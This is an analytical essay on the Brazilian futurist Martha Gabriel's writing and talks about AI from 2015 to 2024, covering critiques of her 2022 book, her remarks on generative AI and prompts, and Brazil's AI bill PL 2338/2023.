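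The scenarios are good advice, and thinking in terms of "and" is a useful correction for anyone who believes the only options are to worship AI or ban it. But some decisions still require an "or". If the hiring software rejects an applicant and the recruiter wants to interview her, the company has to follow one of them, and working side by side doesn't determine which.

In a related criticism, Almeida writes that Gabriel doesn't adequately discuss the boundary between human authority, with its emotions and subjectivity, and a mechanical practice that pursues results without necessarily attending to the means or the social context. More generally, he finds that she treats the ethics of the hybrid world superficially and leaves moral questions for the reader to take up later. He also objects to the book's portrayal of AI as unlimited, citing pages 90 and 91, where she describes unlimited possibilities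 for combining human and artificial bodies and minds. He asks whether technology should set the only limits, or whether people can and should set ethical ones.

He concedes that the book is only an introduction and that its first pages make this clear. Its fourteen pages on safety and ethics are about a ninth of the text, well above the five pages at most that *Você, eu e os robôs* gave to the ethics of machines. Being an introduction is a fair defence of the book's brevity. It is a weaker defence of leaving out limits on use, because a beginner can easily understand that society might forbid some uses of a technology.

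Gabriel's list of things AI must not do only partly fills that gap. A rule against bias would require a facial recognition system to identify everyone equally well, but it wouldn't settle whether the police should be allowed to use the system on a crowd. That decision matters more as the system becomes more accurate.

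## What she has said since ChatGPT

Gabriel finished the text of her 2022 book six months before ChatGPT appeared, so her views on generative AI come from other sources. The ones that carry a date are a 2023 book and, from the first eight months of 2024, an essay, a panel discussion and a talk. She must have said more, since she speaks for a living and writes columns for two magazines. Nothing in the essay, the write-up of the panel or the announcements of the book and the talk concerns superintelligence, loss of control over AI, or the worry that people will get worse at thinking if they let machines do it for them. The latest item dates from August 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since.

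*Liderando o Futuro* ("Leading the future"; Gabriel, 2023) is the weakest evidence of how she reacted to ChatGPT. It is aimed at professionals and companies that want to stay relevant in a fast-changing market. According to the blurb, the future neither waits nor forgives a lack of preparation, and the book is meant to make readers "future ready" through futurism, innovation, critical thinking and "strategic ambidexterity", roughly the ability to run today's business while preparing for tomorrow's. The blurb does not list AI among the book's subjects, and the book may have been finished before ChatGPT came out.

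### Language without limits

Gabriel's short essay in early 2024 for *Organicom*, a communication journal at USP, is entirely about AI. Gabriel writes that AI stayed in research laboratories for most of its seventy years. From about 2010, more computing power and abundant data made it useful to businesses, but only through the few specialists who controlled it. ChatGPT made AI accessible to everyone in November 2022, because people could now talk to the machine instead of programming it.

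Gabriel writes that AI systems are also learning the languages of animals, brain activity and dreams, since all of these consist of patterns that a machine can decode. She quotes the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the limit of our language is the limit of our world, and concludes that with AI our reach becomes "virtualmente infinito" (virtually infinite). She compares this to the universal translator in *Star Trek*.

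Wittgenstein's remark doesn't help Gabriel much. If a Brazilian's world ends where her language ends, a machine that translates whale calls into Portuguese gives her more Portuguese sentences but leaves out anything in the calls that Portuguese can't express. The translation could still be wonderful, but it wouldn't make her reach infinite.

"Accessible to everyone" also needs a qualification. Anyone with an internet connection could open ChatGPT in early 2024, but OpenAI decided which requests to refuse and how much to charge for the better version. Gabriel had asked "who owns what" about WhatsApp and Google in *Você, eu e os robôs*, but she doesn't ask it here.

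In her 2022 book, Gabriel used deepfakes and brain-computer interfaces as examples of how technology amplifies risks. In the 2024 essay, she presents machines that produce "hyper-real" artificial content and decode brain activity as part of a great expansion of human creativity and communication. She names no risks there, not even forged videos or the question of who may read a decoded dream. The essay is very short and celebratory, though, and she was talking about risks again within months, so the omission doesn't mean she had stopped worrying.

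### The Insper panel

On 24 June 2024 Gabriel spoke on a panel about AI and startups at Insper, the São Paulo college, alongside João Pedro Brasileiro, who runs the corporate-innovation platform Innovation Latam, and Rodrigo Amantea, the head of Insper's entrepreneurship centre. Steiw reports in *Como a IA está acelerando as transformações no mundo das startups* ("How AI is speeding up change in the startup world") that she said even people who work in technology and were used to acceleration, herself included, now feel suffocated by it.

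She then said that even a perfectly healthy brain can process nothing without data, and that the same is true of AI. She therefore saw the main problems as data bias, security and privacy. Bias makes good-quality data essential, and companies will not share sensitive information until a platform guarantees that the data remain theirs.

This is narrower than her 2022 account, in which data were one of three sources of bias, though a panel remark doesn't have to cover everything.

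Gabriel's most developed argument was that in "cognitive production", value has moved to the prompt, the instruction a person gives an AI system. She compared this to industrial automation, which replaced artisans' handmade goods with better and much cheaper products and moved value from the person who made the object to whoever held the patent, the design and the production system. She said people were already registering their prompts instead of the finished product.

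The analogy is a good one, but it suggests that the winner will be whoever owns the AI model. The model is the nearest thing to the factory, and the person writing the prompt only rents it. A patent keeps competitors out for years, whereas anyone who sees a prompt can copy it, and a newer model may not need such careful wording. The other panellists also gave reasons for doubt. Brasileiro pointed out that users sometimes don't have to type prompts and can just chat with the AI. Amantea warned that if a startup sells something easy and widely available, its corporate customers will make it themselves and the startup will last six months. That warning seems to apply to a business built on one clever prompt.

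She spoke only briefly about jobs. She said a company using generative AI doesn't need to invest heavily in teams, so traditional firms can acquire the speed that used to be a startup's main advantage. She treated this as a competitive problem for startups. It also means firms can do the same work with fewer people, but Steiw doesn't report any comments from her about the people they no longer need.

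She expected a few companies to end up dominant, as they had after the internet's crowded early years. In *Você, eu e os robôs*, she treated such concentration as a reason to worry, but at Insper she called it "interesting" for entrepreneurs, with dominance going to the players who know how to play the game more broadly. The audience probably explains some of the difference. She also reminded her listeners that generative AI is only the popular kind, and that other forms of AI matter as much or more. This was useful to point out in 2024, when many companies were treating a chatbot as their whole AI strategy.

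### Who creates the future

Seven weeks later, on 14 August, Gabriel gave an hour-long talk in São Paulo at an event held by Twilio, which sells software for communicating with customers. The abstract of *Leading the Future* (Gabriel, 2024) begins, "The future happens for some, but it is strategically created by others." Gabriel argues that when things moved slowly, people could predict the future and plan for it in a straight line. Now that it is opaque, she says, they need techniques for imagining several scenarios and for choosing and creating "the futures that benefit us the most". She promises simple techniques that anyone can use.

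The abstract doesn't mention AI, but the idea applies to it. If some people create the future strategically, they are answerable for what they create, so a company that releases an AI system could not talk about the results as if they were outside its control. The idea goes further than her 2015 essay, which only asked people to adapt.

However, her claim that the future is opaque gives the company an excuse. People usually hold others responsible for what they could have foreseen, and a developer can say that nobody could have foreseen this. Her earlier advice that businesses outline at least three negative scenarios weakens that excuse, because a company that has written down a bad outcome can hardly call it unimaginable afterwards.

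The harder problem is who counts as "us". Suppose a firm in Twilio's audience buys software that answers its customers' calls, and lets its call-centre staff go. The firm has chosen and created a future that benefits it, but the staff had no say in the purchase, even if they attended the talk and drew excellent scenarios of their own. Anyone can use techniques for seeing futures, as Gabriel promises, but the power to bring one about is much less evenly spread. An individual who lacks that power may have to get it through a union, a court or a vote.

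### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil has been trying to write general rules for such cases. PL 2338/2023, which Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced in May 2023, would sort AI systems by risk, ban some uses and give people affected by high-risk systems rights, including the right to an explanation and to human review. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais state, dates the approved substitute text to 10 December 2024. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which was still examining it when Kalil analysed documents from 2023 to 2025 in *Antropologia da regulação algorítmica* ("Anthropology of algorithmic regulation").

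In her dated statements, Gabriel takes no position on the bill or on whether the state should regulate AI at all. The bill was in the Senate during all three of her 2024 appearances, so she could have commented on it. But those appearances were a short essay on language and two events for business audiences, where most people wouldn't state a position, so her silence isn't evidence that she supports or opposes it.

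Kalil traces the bill to a commission of jurists that the Senate set up in early 2022 to prepare a draft, before the popular generative tools existed, so it wasn't a reaction to ChatGPT either. Gabriel was finishing her AI book at about the same time. The Senate's text also restricts live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for the police, which is the sort of limit on use that Almeida wanted Gabriel's book to discuss.

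In her remarks at Insper, Gabriel says companies should withhold sensitive data until the platform guarantees its protection. A large company can insist on this commercial safeguard, but a person whose application the company's software rejects usually has no contract with the platform and nothing to withhold. That is one argument for putting rights in law.

Even the company may have little leverage if the platform is foreign. Kalil describes "regulatory dumping", in which technology companies put more money into governance and safety where the rules are strict, and can leave countries of the Global South with less protection and more exposure to harm. She uses the idea to analyse unequal rules, and doesn't measure any particular company's spending. If she is right, a guarantee available to a customer in Paris may not be available to one in São Paulo, and Brazilian customers would have to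 rely on Brazilian law for the missing protection.

Kalil also finds that the Brazilian debate treats AI in three overlapping ways: as innovation, as a public problem and as infrastructure. Gabriel's statements since ChatGPT treat it almost entirely as innovation. She does use the word infrastructure in the *Organicom* essay, but for the computing power and data that made modern AI possible. Kalil's meaning is more physical and includes the energy, water and land that make Brazil attractive as a base for the industry. Those resources also matter to the question of who benefits from AI in Brazil.

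### Before and after

On whether machines will be partners or rivals, Gabriel has not changed her mind. The merger she called cibridismo in 2015 and the hybrid world in 2022 becomes "symbiosis" in 2024. (Biologists also use that word for parasites, but she plainly means a happy one.)

However, in 2015 Gabriel expected the greatest cognitive revolution since Gutenberg's press, and in 2024 she thought it might be the greatest in human history. She doesn't support the larger claim with stronger evidence. The earlier essay cited the experiments with pencil and paper, while the later one relies on a quotation and a television series. The new claim is also hard to reconcile with her statement that language is the human operating system and AI a powerful upgrade to it, because that would surely make acquiring language the bigger event.

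Her tone on dependence is milder. In 2015 she said that people who failed to master technology became its slaves. At Insper she said they were "fora do eixo e das oportunidades" (outside the main line of things and cut off from opportunities). She still advises people to learn to use the tools, with the same threat behind the advice, so her vocabulary has changed more than her view.

In the essay, Gabriel says that using AI takes only an easy, natural conversation. On the panel, she said that training people was one of the two main challenges for organisations of every size, according to the statistics she follows. These claims seem to conflict, but both can be true if the difficulty lies in judging what the machine produces, and she did list critical thinking among the skills people need. But people who accept fluent answers all day get little practice at doubting them. In 2015 she recognised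 that people remember less when they can look things up, but she doesn't extend this idea to reasoning in her dated statements since ChatGPT.

Gabriel's views have changed most on obsolescence. In 2015 she saw technology as a threat to routine workers and intermediaries. By June 2024 she was arguing that the finished product itself was losing value. That also affects people who had looked safer, such as translators and illustrators, who make the thing the customer wants. On the newer argument, they are in the position of artisans when the factory opened. Gabriel says the value is moving to the prompt and advises people to follow it. But a single prompt can produce a thousand illustrations, and she doesn't estimate how many people could make a living from prompting.

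This also affects her old division of labour, in which machines answer while humans ask, feel and create. She revised the part about creating in her 2024 essay, where machines create content, though she still expects human creativity to expand with their help. She has kept the part about questions. When Brasileiro told the Insper audience to build teams of AI agents, saying that humans were made for ideas and machines for work, Gabriel added a line from Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, that machines are for answers and humans for questions. In 2026 that no longer describes what AI can do. Current systems write, draw, compose and program, and an agent with a broad goal works out for itself which questions to pursue. Nobody has settled whether a machine can feel anything, but a chatbot can offer convincing sympathy, and that will satisfy some customers. People can still decide which goals are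 worth pursuing, and they have good reason to keep that decision for themselves, although most employees already had it made for them.
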